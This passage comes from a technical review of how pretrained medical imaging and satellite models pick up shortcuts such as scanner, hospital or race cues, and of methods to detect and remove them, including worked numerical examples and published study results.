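In another experiment, Jabbour and colleagues replaced the traits with two slightly different strengths of a smoothing filter to create the link without changing which patients were in the training data. When the filters were hard to tell apart, the head on pneumonia features reached 0.82, the same as a network trained without the link. When they were easy to tell apart, the head reached only 0.69, compared with 0.53 for fine-tuning all layers from ImageNet.

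The researchers then added the same link to the pneumonia data at varying strengths. A weak link did little harm, but a strong one removed most of the advantage of pretraining for the filters that were easier to distinguish. Pretraining on a related diagnosis therefore helps only if the source data are reasonably free of the misleading link, and a developer who downloads a pretrained network often can't check this.

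### Race as a cue that travels between hospitals

A network can usually recognise sex and age from visible anatomy, but radiologists generally believed that X-rays don't reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). The AUCs, including those from tests on other hospitals' data, were 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

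None of the simple explanations the researchers tested accounted for how well the networks predicted race from X-rays. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks still performed well after the researchers clipped the brightest parts of the images to remove information about bone density. They also did well when trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, so it is unlikely that they were only detecting where a patient had been scanned.

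Jabbour and colleagues had predicted race with an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues contrast this with their own results and suggest that transfer learning may have reduced the earlier study's performance. A shortage of data could also explain the difference. Only 9% of Jabbour and colleagues' patients were Black, so their network would have learned from about 75 Black patients. The 95% confidence interval for their AUC ran from 0.54 to 0.79.

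In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it and trained a new head to predict race. The AUCs were 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients. The researchers conclude that networks trained for other tasks are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

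The experiment shows that the features encode race, but not that the disease predictions rely on it. It also lacks the comparison with random features that Glocker and colleagues made in their 2021 study.

In Banerjee and colleagues' results, networks trained on one of three chest X-ray collections recognised Black patients in the other two with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Cues to race therefore remain available when a classifier moves to another hospital, whereas a hospital's mark may disappear. If the link between race and the recorded diagnosis is similar at both hospitals, a classifier that relies on race can pass external validation without the fall in accuracy that would reveal the problem.

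Models don't predict race equally well from every kind of medical data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well across institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't generalise well, apparently because the networks relied on other traits that differed between the racial groups in the training data. But Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without images.

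### Unequal performance within and between hospitals

A model's average performance can stay the same while its performance for one group worsens. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined this risk in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, using 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. They reduced a foundation model's features to a few dimensions and tested whether the values were distributed differently across sexes and racial groups. They did the same for an ordinary network, then measured how well each model detected disease in each group.

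The test measures the largest gap between the shares of two groups that fall below the same value. If 60% of women and 45% of men fall below some value, and no other value gives a wider gap, the test statistic is 0.15. With 5,000 people in each group, a gap of only about 0.03 is statistically significant, so a significant difference in the features can be too small to matter. It can also reflect a real difference in how common a disease is. Comparing how well the model detects disease in each group gives better evidence of harm. The foundation model was worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients than in patients overall, and it was worse at recognising women's X-rays that had no findings.

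Developers can often reduce such gaps on their own data, but the improvement may not last when the model is used elsewhere. Yang, Zhang, Gichoya and colleagues tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), mainly with chest X-rays from several countries. Correcting models' use of demographic shortcuts made them fairer on data like their training data, but the models that were fairest there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models whose features encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in new settings.

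The same classifier can detect disease equally well in men and women at one hospital but not at another. Suppose it detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If 80% of sick men and 80% of sick women at the first hospital have severe disease, it detects 88% of both. If women at the second hospital come for treatment earlier, so that only 20% of their cases are severe, while the men's share remains 80%, it detects 67% of sick women and 88% of sick men. A hospital therefore needs to measure the gap in detection rates on its own patients, which requires enough confirmed diagnoses in each group.

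### Night-time light and household wealth

The same questions arise when researchers use satellite images to map poverty. Household wealth surveys are expensive and rare in many countries, but satellites record night-time brightness everywhere, and brighter places tend to be richer. In *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016) trained a network already pretrained on ImageNet to predict night-time brightness from daytime images. They then used its features in a linear model to predict wealth in five African countries.

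Night-time light is a weak measure of wealth among the poorest places because many of them are almost equally dark. Daytime images show roofs, roads and fields, so features learned by predicting brightness from these images can still help distinguish one dark village from another. Models using these features explained 55% to 75% of the variation in average household assets between places, depending on the country. Models trained in one country were less accurate in another, but often not by much.

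Later work suggests that night-time light isn't needed as a source task when enough surveys are available. In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being in Africa*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) trained networks directly on wealth data from about 20,000 villages. The networks explained about 70% of the variation in wealth in countries left out of training.

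Such figures can hide poor performance among towns or among villages. Suppose half of all places are towns with an average wealth score of 2, the other half are villages with an average of 0, and scores have a variance of 1 within each half. The difference between the two averages adds another 1, so the total variance is 2. A model that recognises only whether a place is a town explains half of the total variance but none of the variance among villages, so an aid agency could not use it to find the poorest villages.

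A model that predicts wealth by distinguishing towns from rural areas resembles the pneumonia classifier, whose AUC was much higher on pooled X-rays than within either hospital. But towns really are wealthier in most countries, so a test in a new country might not reveal that the model relies on this distinction. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) compared urban and rural areas in ten countries and found disparities that can affect who receives aid.

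## How can one tell whether a model relies on a shortcut?

A single measure of overall performance can't show whether a model relies on a shortcut, because a model can perform well without detecting the disease at all. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 patients, of whom 60% are ill at A and 10% at B. A model recognises only the hospital, and gives every patient at A a score of 0.6 and every patient at B a score of 0.1.

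The AUC compares each of the 700 ill patients with each of the 1,300 healthy ones, which makes 910,000 pairs. A tie counts as half a correct ranking.

| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Ranking | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 600 × 900 = 540,000 | Right | 540,000 |
| A | A | 600 × 400 = 240,000 | Tied | 120,000 |
| B | B | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | Tied | 45,000 |
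| B | A | 100 × 400 = 40,000 | Wrong | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 705,000/910,000, or about 0.77. Within either hospital every pair is tied, so the AUC is exactly 0.50.

Pooling also inflates the AUC of a model that has some real skill. If a model has an AUC of 0.70 within each hospital but ranks everyone at A above everyone at B, its pooled AUC is (540,000 + 0.70 × 330,000)/910,000, or about 0.85. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives an artificial example in which horizontal position on a map predicts point density with an AUC of 0.73 over the whole map, but only 0.47 and 0.50 in its two parts.

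The tests below are ordered roughly from the weakest evidence of reliance to the strongest. The exception is external validation, which comes last because it measures whether performance holds elsewhere, whatever the reason.

### Reading the cue out of the features

The easiest test is to freeze the model's features and train a new head to predict the cue. If the new head does no better than chance, the model is unlikely to be using the cue, but a better result doesn't show that it is. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compares this method to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

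If a new head can predict a property from a model's features, that doesn't prove the original model relies on that property, even when both tasks need exactly the same features. Suppose an object's colour depends on h₁ + h₂ and its shape on h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are features. The original head, with weights (1, 1), classifies colour and doesn't use shape, but a new head with weights (1, −1) can predict shape perfectly from the same two features.

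Successfully predicting a demographic attribute from a model's features is also too common to single out a bad model. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that age, race and sex could be predicted from the features of disease classifiers for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images.

A stronger version of the test removes the attribute information that the new head can use and checks whether diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 patient attributes and ten X-ray findings in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, using frozen features from six pretrained models. They subtracted the part of each feature that an attribute predicts linearly, retrained the head for the finding, and measured how much its AUC fell.

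| Attribute | AUC for reading it from the features | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read had the least effect on the fall. The fall depended much more on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding among the hospital's patients, which explained about half of the variation.

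However, a large fall in performance doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and cause fluid to build up, so removing its traces also removes real signs of several findings. A small fall doesn't rule one out either, because the researchers retrained the head, which could then switch to other features. The test therefore shows whether a head needs the information, not whether the original head used it. The subtraction was also only linear, and a small non-linear network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91 afterwards.

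In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 automatic shortcut-detection methods on artificial features, and three reported a shortcut every time in data without one. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false positives. But when two groups' features differed by only 0.2 standard deviations, just five methods reported a shortcut, presumably including the three that always do, so the seven-method rule would have missed the difference. The planted "shortcut" was only a difference in features between groups, and no diagnosis depended on it, so agreement among these methods is better evidence that features encode a group difference than that a model relies on it.

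### Scoring within groups and matching the test set

Researchers can calculate the AUC separately for each hospital and compare it with the AUC for all patients pooled, because recognising the hospital can't help a model rank patients within it. The pooled and separate AUCs will be equal if ill patients' scores have the same distribution at both hospitals and healthy patients' scores do too. A higher pooled AUC means that the scores also reflect something else that differs between the hospitals, which could be a shortcut, such as a scanner's mark, or a real difference in the severity of the disease.

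Even if the AUCs were equal, the model could still use a shortcut that distinguishes smaller groups within each group. Zech and colleagues found that networks could recognise both the hospital and the department within it. Pneumonia rates can differ greatly between emergency departments and wards, so a model could score better by recognising the department, even in a test limited to one hospital.

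Unequal performance between groups is not evidence that a model relies on group membership. In Kim and colleagues' study, the AUCs for different racial groups differed by 0.069 on average, more than 40 times the drop in AUC from removing information about race. Differences in how common the findings were in each group explained the gap better than reliance on race did.

Matching extends the idea to many cues at once. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network to detect fractures in hip X-rays. Only 3% of the images showed one. For each test, they kept the 207 test images with fractures and chose about as many without, making the two groups increasingly alike:

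| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which includes chance (0.5), so there is no sign that the network could detect the fracture itself. The hospital variables alone, without any image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. The network could have learned these variables from the images, since it could identify the scanner model almost perfectly. The scanner was also the largest source of variation between the images in features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, so a model built on those features would have had easy access to information about the scanner.

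When the researchers applied the same procedure to another group's hip fracture model, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer recorded variables to match on in that case, but the result shows that matching doesn't necessarily lower a good model's AUC.

A partial fall in performance after matching is harder to interpret than a fall to chance. Healthy people who resemble the patients can be hard to classify for legitimate reasons, such as age-related bone changes that look like damage. Matching also discards data and can't account for unrecorded cues. Tan and colleagues matched participants by age and sex before training, so that those cues wouldn't help the model during training. Badgeley and colleagues matched only the test data, which shows whether a trained model has learned to use the matched cues.

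Researchers can resample the test set, drawing some patients more often than others, instead of discarding people. Glocker and colleagues did this to give racial groups the same size, age distribution and disease frequency. In one collection, their model had wrongly classified as clear 23% of the X-rays that showed a finding in Black patients, compared with 20% in white patients. After resampling, the rate was 20% for both, so the difference had come from who was in the test set. But even after resampling, the model detected 72% of cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients and 78% in white patients, so something other than the balanced traits must explain that gap.

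### Changing the cue and keeping the content

Matching compares different people, who may differ in unmeasured ways. Editing an image avoids this problem because the patient stays the same. DeGrave and colleagues edited the letters on chest X-rays, and Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to images.

Testing for a shortcut by editing images requires a control, since any alteration might change a model's output. Suppose adding a hospital's marker to 1,000 images changes 80 diagnoses, and adding a meaningless patch of the same size changes 15. The difference, 65, is a better estimate of the marker's own effect than 80. If the marker came from a hospital where the disease was common, a model that learned the shortcut should mostly switch diagnoses from healthy to ill, while a general disturbance could switch them in either direction.

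If editing a cue clearly changes a model's predictions, that is direct evidence that the model relies on that cue. When the predictions don't change, the model may still rely on other cues, or on the same cue in a form the edit didn't capture. Many cues are spread across the whole image. A scanner, for example, affects noise and contrast everywhere, and an artificial imitation of its effects may miss whatever the network responds to.

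To test whether a model relies on the scanner, a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on two machines, so that the tissue and stain are identical and only the scanner differs. This doesn't test whether the model relies on the stain, which was fixed before the slide was scanned. That test requires neighbouring slices stained by different laboratories. With brain scans, the person has to lie down again in the second machine, so their position changes as well as the scanner.

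The study therefore also needs repeat images from the same machine. If a patient's predicted probability of dementia typically moves by 0.02 between two scans on one scanner and by 0.15 between scanners, most of the larger difference comes from the change of machine. This may be because the network learned to associate one scanner with dementia, or because the second machine produces blurrier images that hide the signs of disease. A shift towards the diagnosis that was more common on the second scanner in the training data would favour the first explanation.

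### Varying how strongly the cue is encoded

It is hard to test whether a model uses age as a shortcut, because nobody can reliably edit a person's age out of an X-ray. Age is also a real risk factor for many diseases, so using it isn't always wrong. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) designed a test for such cases in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes a model's errors less equal across ages without considerably improving its performance.

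Their method trains many versions of a disease classifier that differ in how strongly they encode age. Each version has a second head that predicts age from the same features. During training, the researchers multiply this head's corrections to the layers below by a chosen number. A positive number makes the features encode age more strongly, while a negative one reverses the corrections, so the layers learn to make age harder to predict. With 25 settings and five random starts for each, they trained 125 models.

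The researchers then froze each model's features and trained a linear head to measure how well they predicted age. To measure inequality, they estimated how the chance of a positive result changes with age, separately among people with and without the disease, and averaged the sizes of the two slopes. If this average is s, the odds of a positive result change over ten years by a factor of roughly

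e^(10s)

A value of 0.02 corresponds to a change of about 22% per decade. The test indicates a shortcut if the errors become more unequal as the model encodes age more strongly.

They applied it to classifiers for fluid around the lungs, using either all the available X-rays, a selection that strengthened the link with age, or one that balanced the ages. They also tested a classifier for skin conditions. A positive correlation below means that models that encoded age more strongly had more unequal errors.

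| Condition and training data | Age difference between people with and without it | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, all images | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, stronger link with age | 11.2 years | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, balanced ages | close to zero | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The test detected the planted link and found nothing significant when the link was absent. It also confirmed that how well a model encodes age is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it relies on a shortcut. Among models whose features predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had errors that changed by about 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on the stronger link. The test also indicated a shortcut in the original classifier for fluid, even though that model encoded age weakly. A linear head predicted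 age with an error of 11.9 years, not much better than the 13.6 years from always guessing the average.

Brown and colleagues conclude that the acne classifier's errors were unequal for some reason other than a shortcut, perhaps because acne looks different in older people. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they take as a sign of a shortcut, and only one of the two results is significant at the usual threshold. The correlation was much clearer for enlarged hearts and race, at 0.47.

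The method doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does. It also needs a record of the attribute for each patient, enough people in every group, and settings that change the encoding over a wide range. Because it requires retraining, it tests a way of building a model rather than one finished model. To apply it to the dementia classifier, a researcher would add a head that predicts the scanner, train the network at many settings, and check whether errors become more unequal between scanners as the encoding changes. PathoROB's experiment instead leaves the encoding unchanged and varies the link between hospital and diagnosis.

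### Why a drop at a new hospital is ambiguous

External validation can catch a shortcut that nobody suspected, because nobody has to name the cue first. But it doesn't show why a model's score falls. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues list differences in patients, standard of care and how hospitals define measurements among the factors that change a model's AUC.

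The preprint *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024) shows how much a model's performance can vary between settings. CRUSADE is a risk score for heart patients that doesn't use images, so it can't have learned a scanner's mark. Its first external validation gave an AUC of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. After nine validations, the average was 0.69, and the true AUCs varied between settings with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the true AUCs follow a normal distribution, the AUC at a new hospital would likely fall between about 0.50 and 0.88. A model can therefore do poorly at a new hospital even after a good external validation, so one bad result doesn't prove that it relies on a shortcut.

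Reweighting the home hospital's test patients to resemble the new hospital's in age and severity can help explain a drop in performance. In the earlier example of severe and mild cases, the classifier's sensitivity fell from 88% to 67% at a hospital where only a fifth of cases were severe. Reweighting the home patients so that a fifth of their cases are severe also lowers sensitivity at home to 67%, so the difference in severity accounts for the whole drop.

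The other comparison is with a model trained at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai classifier scored 0.802 on images from its own hospital and 0.717 on the NIH images, a drop of 0.085. But the classifier trained on NIH images scored only 0.750 on them. So even when each classifier is tested at its own hospital, the NIH score is 0.052 lower, which is more than half of the drop. The labels may be partly responsible for this difference, because the two hospitals used different language-processing systems to extract them from radiologists' reports. A shortcut could still explain some of the rest of the drop.

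A model can rely on a shortcut and still perform just as well on external data, as it might if the shortcut were based on race. External validation therefore complements tests of particular cues but can't replace them.

### What a claim of useful transfer needs

A model may pass all these tests without having benefited from pretraining. To check for a benefit, researchers should compare it with a model of the same architecture trained from scratch on the same target data. They should tune both with equal care and test them on the same patients.

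Researchers also need to compare frozen with fine-tuned features. Frozen features show what pretraining supplied, while fine-tuning also shows what the target data can add or correct. If only the fine-tuned version does well, as with Tan and colleagues' dementia classifiers, the score is weak evidence about the pretrained features. A frozen network with random weights is another useful control.

Comparing frozen features with training from scratch at one sample size isn't enough. Tan and colleagues' frozen features were slightly ahead with 100 people but clearly behind with 997. Comparisons on small samples also need confidence intervals for the difference between the methods.

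Finally, the comparison has to include sites that were left out of training entirely. With data from several hospitals, researchers can leave out each one in turn and train both versions on the rest. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Version | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at the hospital left out |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.88 |

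An ordinary test would show a benefit of 0.01 from pretraining, but the benefit at a new hospital is 0.08. Pretraining could also help less at a new hospital than in the ordinary test, if the pretrained network carries a shortcut that the training hospitals never exposed. Tan and colleagues could have run this experiment with their three cohorts, and without it nobody knows which pattern the age network would follow.

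### How leakage imitates transfer

All of these comparisons fail if information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. The most familiar form of this leakage occurs when images from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. Glocker and colleagues used 127,118 images from 42,884 patients, about three per patient, from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. If a patient has three images and one is in the test set, a random split that assigns 80% of images to training has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of putting at least one of the patient's other two images in the training set.

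A network can exploit this because chest X-rays identify people rather well. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data* describes a network that decides whether two X-rays show the same person. It reached an AUC of 0.987 on CheXpert without training on that dataset. A classifier that recognises a patient can repeat the diagnosis it learned from an earlier image, which will often be right if the disease is chronic.

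If images of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch on the same split doesn't necessarily cancel the error. Pretrained features may make individual patients easier to recognise, in which case the pretrained network would gain more from the overlap than the baseline, and its lead would look like useful transfer. Splitting the data by patient, so that all of a person's images are in the same set, removes the overlap.

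Reusing a pretrained model can also leak test data, because the pretraining corpus may contain it. A network pretrained on the test images without labels has already fitted its features to those images. If the corpus also included the radiologists' reports, the network may have learned from text that states the diagnosis. A baseline trained from scratch was trained on neither the test images nor their reports. A hospital that supplied no data for fine-tuning is still not external if its images were used in pretraining.

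Kim and colleagues guarded against overlap between pretraining and test data when they tested models on MIMIC-CXR, another public X-ray collection. They left three specialised chest X-ray models out of their main analysis because the models' pretraining data overlapped with MIMIC-CXR, and excluded two more because their pretraining text included MIMIC-CXR reports. This check is possible only when developers disclose their training data.

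Choosing a model's settings by looking at the test score leaks information as well. *AdaptAD* (2026), which adapts a foundation model to classify stages of Alzheimer's disease, sets out a protocol to prevent every leak except the one from pretraining. Every method uses the same split of participants, nobody appears in more than one part, and the researchers make all design choices on validation data. They then make no further changes to the model and test it once on an outside cohort with a different disease frequency. They also report the model's calibration on that cohort, meaning whether, for example, about 30% of the people given a probability of 0.3 have the disease.

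### How often studies make these checks

Few studies of reused medical models come close to this standard. In Phuntsho and colleagues' review of 705 studies that adapted medical foundation models, 24.5% had confirmed independent external validation. The share was similar among MRI studies (33 of 141). Only ten of the 705 studies (1.4%) reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty. Without calibration, a hospital has little basis for correcting a model's probabilities when the disease is rarer there than in the training data.

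The review could count only the checks it identified in published reports, so some researchers may have made checks that they didn't describe. External validation alone also doesn't show whether a model helps doctors or patients. None of the 705 studies met the reviewers' criteria for strong evidence.

About two thirds of the studies (473) contained a controlled comparison, meaning that they compared versions of the same pretrained model or removed parts of one. These studies showed no consistent ranking of frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned models. Such a comparison can show which way of adapting a model works best, but it doesn't have to include a network trained from scratch, so we can't infer from the count how many studies showed that pretraining helped at all.

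*Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026), a review of models that combine several kinds of medical data, suggests that calibration is less rare in some neighbouring fields. Among studies whose titles named a nomogram (a chart for calculating risk) or a model built from measured image features, 62% reported calibration, compared with 20% of the others. The 1.4% therefore applies to adapted foundation models, not to medical AI in general. In the review's update, an estimated 41% of studies gave any measure of uncertainty for the improvement they claimed, but only 4.3% combined external validation, calibration and an assessment of whether the model would lead to better decisions.

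## What removes inherited shortcuts, and what does it cost?

The remedy that takes the least computation is to replace only the network's head. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that this can work even if the network learned from heavily biased data. After training on the biased data, the researcher collects a smaller set in which the cue doesn't predict the label, such as one with equal numbers of patients and healthy people from every scanner. The researcher then freezes the rest of the network and fits a new linear head to the features it produces for the balanced set.

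Suppose a disease feature matches the diagnosis in 90% of people, and a feature that identifies the scanner matches it in 99% of the biased data. If both features are coded as 1 or −1 and their errors are independent, a head fitted to the biased data by least squares gives the disease feature a weight of about 0.08 and the scanner feature about 0.92. In the balanced set, the scanner feature matches the diagnosis only half the time, so a new head fitted to that set gives it no weight and is right for 90% of people.

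No head can make the disease feature more accurate, though. If training on balanced data from the start would have produced a feature that is right 95% of the time, retraining the head leaves twice as many errors as that feature would.

Yang and colleagues report such gaps from Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with artificial images, which paired a handwritten digit with an item of clothing or a small photograph. The digit was the shortcut, and its correlation with the label was 99%. With clothing, retraining the head gave 94% accuracy, compared with 97% for a network trained directly on balanced images. With photographs, the figures were 81% and 90%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to features that the network never developed because the shortcut had already reduced the training error.

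### Damage below the last layer

To find out which layers a shortcut affects, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of networks side by side. The networks in each pair shared some layers, which learned from images without the shortcut. The other layers learned from those same images in one network and from images with the shortcut in the other. Tsoy and Konstantinov also did the reverse, training the shared layers on images with the shortcut.

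Invented error rates on clean test images show what such a comparison can reveal:

| Layers below the head learned from | Head learned from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Clean images | 10% |
| Clean images | Biased images | 35% |
| Biased images | Clean images | 20% |
| Biased images | Biased images | 50% |

Retraining the head on clean images reduces the error from 50% to 20%, which is still 10 points above the clean network. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this gap forgetting, meaning that the lower layers have lost features that predict the label on clean data. To measure a separate effect, encoding, they compare two networks whose heads both learned from biased images. The error is 15 points higher when the lower layers also learned from biased images, because those layers make the shortcut easier to use.

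The researchers divided four kinds of network into six blocks each and fine-tuned them on three datasets with a planted shortcut. No single block accounted for all the damage. Early layers contributed mostly to encoding and later ones mostly to forgetting, but the pattern varied so much with the dataset and architecture that the researchers advise against any general rule about which layers to correct. The shortcuts came from the fine-tuning data, so an inherited shortcut could be distributed differently across the layers.

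### Fine-tuning without distorting good features

Changing the lower layers' weights to correct them can also damage features that already work. Suppose a network has a single feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two signs of disease, and its head outputs vh. Pretraining has left b₁ and b₂ at 1. If the correct output is x₁ + x₂, the feature is already correct and the head only needs v = 1. But the new head starts at v = 0, and x₂ is 0 for everyone in the target data.

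If all the weights change together in small steps, v and b₁ both rise until their product is 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because the target data contain no information about x₂. The network is now right for everyone in the target data, but it outputs 0.79 instead of 1 for a new patient with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

Training the head alone first avoids this. It brings v to 1, which leaves no error for fine-tuning to correct, so b₁ and b₂ don't change. Kumar and colleagues described the problem and this two-step remedy in 2022. Across ten datasets with a distribution shift, full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on familiar data but 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar data. Training the head first and then fine-tuning was more accurate than full fine-tuning alone on both kinds of data.

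But training the head first protects shortcuts as well as useful knowledge. If x₂ were a scanner's mark, the network would still rely on it fully. This remedy also doesn't correct biased target data, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues found no benefit from it for in-support shifts.

Wortsman and colleagues, also in 2022, proposed averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × new weight

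Here α is between 0 and 1. They found that averaged versions of CLIP were more accurate than fine-tuned ones on shifted images and remained accurate on ordinary images.

Whether averaging helps against a shortcut depends on where the shortcut came from. Suppose a linear model has one weight for a disease sign and one for a scanner mark, and a positive score means disease. A patient has a sign of 1 and a mark of −1, and α is 0.5.

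| Origin of the shortcut | Pretrained weights | Fine-tuned weights | Averaged weights | Patient's score after fine-tuning | Patient's score after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target data | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pretraining | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 1 | 0 |

Averaging weakens the shortcut learned from the target data, and the model now recognises the patient's disease. But it makes the inherited shortcut more influential, because it undoes part of what the model learned about the disease during fine-tuning and leaves the weight on the mark unchanged.

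Averaging also requires an old network that can already do the target task. CLIP can classify images from class names, but the age network would first need a dementia head trained on its frozen features.

### When frozen features do better

If fine-tuning risks damaging good features, it may be better to leave them frozen. In the retinal comparison from Phuntsho and colleagues' review, RETFound's AUC was lower after partial fine-tuning than with frozen features, by 0.064 on the original dataset and 0.204 on the external one. Feature distortion alone doesn't explain both drops well, because in the example above the fine-tuned model fits familiar data and fails only on unfamiliar data. The fine-tuning procedure itself may have worked poorly.

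Other comparisons show how much the answer depends on the model and task. *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* provides the figures for three models that classify diabetic eye disease. The figures for the first CT model come from a study by Pai and colleagues, as reported in Phuntsho and colleagues' review. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) provides the figures for SuPreM, another CT model.

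| Model | Measure | Frozen features | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound, eye disease | Accuracy | 86.8% | 77.1% |
| EyeCLIP, eye disease | Accuracy | 88.2% | 85.8% |
| MedSigLIP, eye disease | Accuracy | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Pai and colleagues' CT model | Balanced accuracy | 0.779 | 0.804 |
| SuPreM, kidney abnormalities | AUC | 0.605 | 0.840 |

Fine-tuning changed only the last two blocks of RETFound and MedSigLIP, and changing all the layers can give a different result. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* reports that full fine-tuning was more accurate on average than a linear probe for every network tested on eye images, although by only 0.91 percentage points for one large network.

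The kidney result probably makes the frozen features look weaker than they are, because the linear probe averaged each feature over the whole feature map, which can dilute the signs of a small lesion.

Pai and colleagues' fine-tuned model outperformed the frozen one when trained on all the data, but lost more accuracy as they reduced the number of labels. The review also describes Enda and colleagues' study of brain tumour slides, in which frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of UNI did about equally well on local data, but the frozen version did better on an outside collection. A higher local score is therefore a poor reason to choose fine-tuning for a model that will be used elsewhere.

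Freezing doesn't guarantee stable performance either, because a frozen network keeps whatever sensitivity to the camera or population it already had. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* trained new heads on one set of eye images and tested them on another without further changes. MedSigLIP's AUC fell by 0.070, to 0.915, while RETFound's fell by 0.286, to 0.697.

### Matching the same tissue across scanners

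Another approach is to make the features themselves less sensitive to the cue. Pathology is well suited to this because laboratories can scan the same slide on several machines. Any difference between the images then comes from the scanner, not the tissue.

In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) had 323 specimens scanned on six machines and used the images while training a classifier to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene, which matters for treating lung cancer. They trained a small network between the frozen foundation model and the classifier to produce similar features for the same specimen on different scanners, and different features for different specimens on the same scanner.

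According to Phuntsho and colleagues, adding a network trained for one mutation raised the AUC with one foundation model from 0.738 to 0.768. The standard deviation of its predictions between scanners, divided by their mean, fell from 0.389 to 0.121. For a mean prediction of 0.5, this would reduce the standard deviation from about 0.19 to 0.06. Reducing sensitivity to the scanner therefore need not lower accuracy, but the result comes from a single cohort and doesn't show how the classifier would do at a new hospital. Another task would also need a new added network.

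*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes SPECTRA, a method that changes the foundation model itself and needs no diagnoses. SPECTRA uses a public collection of images of 46 types of human tissue, with one version for each combination of 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Software aligned the 91 versions so that each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them. SPECTRA's developers trained on 50 versions, covering ten protocols and five scanners, and kept the other 41 for testing.

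At each training step, SPECTRA takes 900 locations in two versions. For a patch from one version, the network has to pick out the same location among the 900 patches from the other. It converts the similarity aⱼ between the patch and each candidate into a probability, which in simplified form is

probability of candidate j = e^(aⱼ/0.07) / Σₖ e^(aₖ/0.07)

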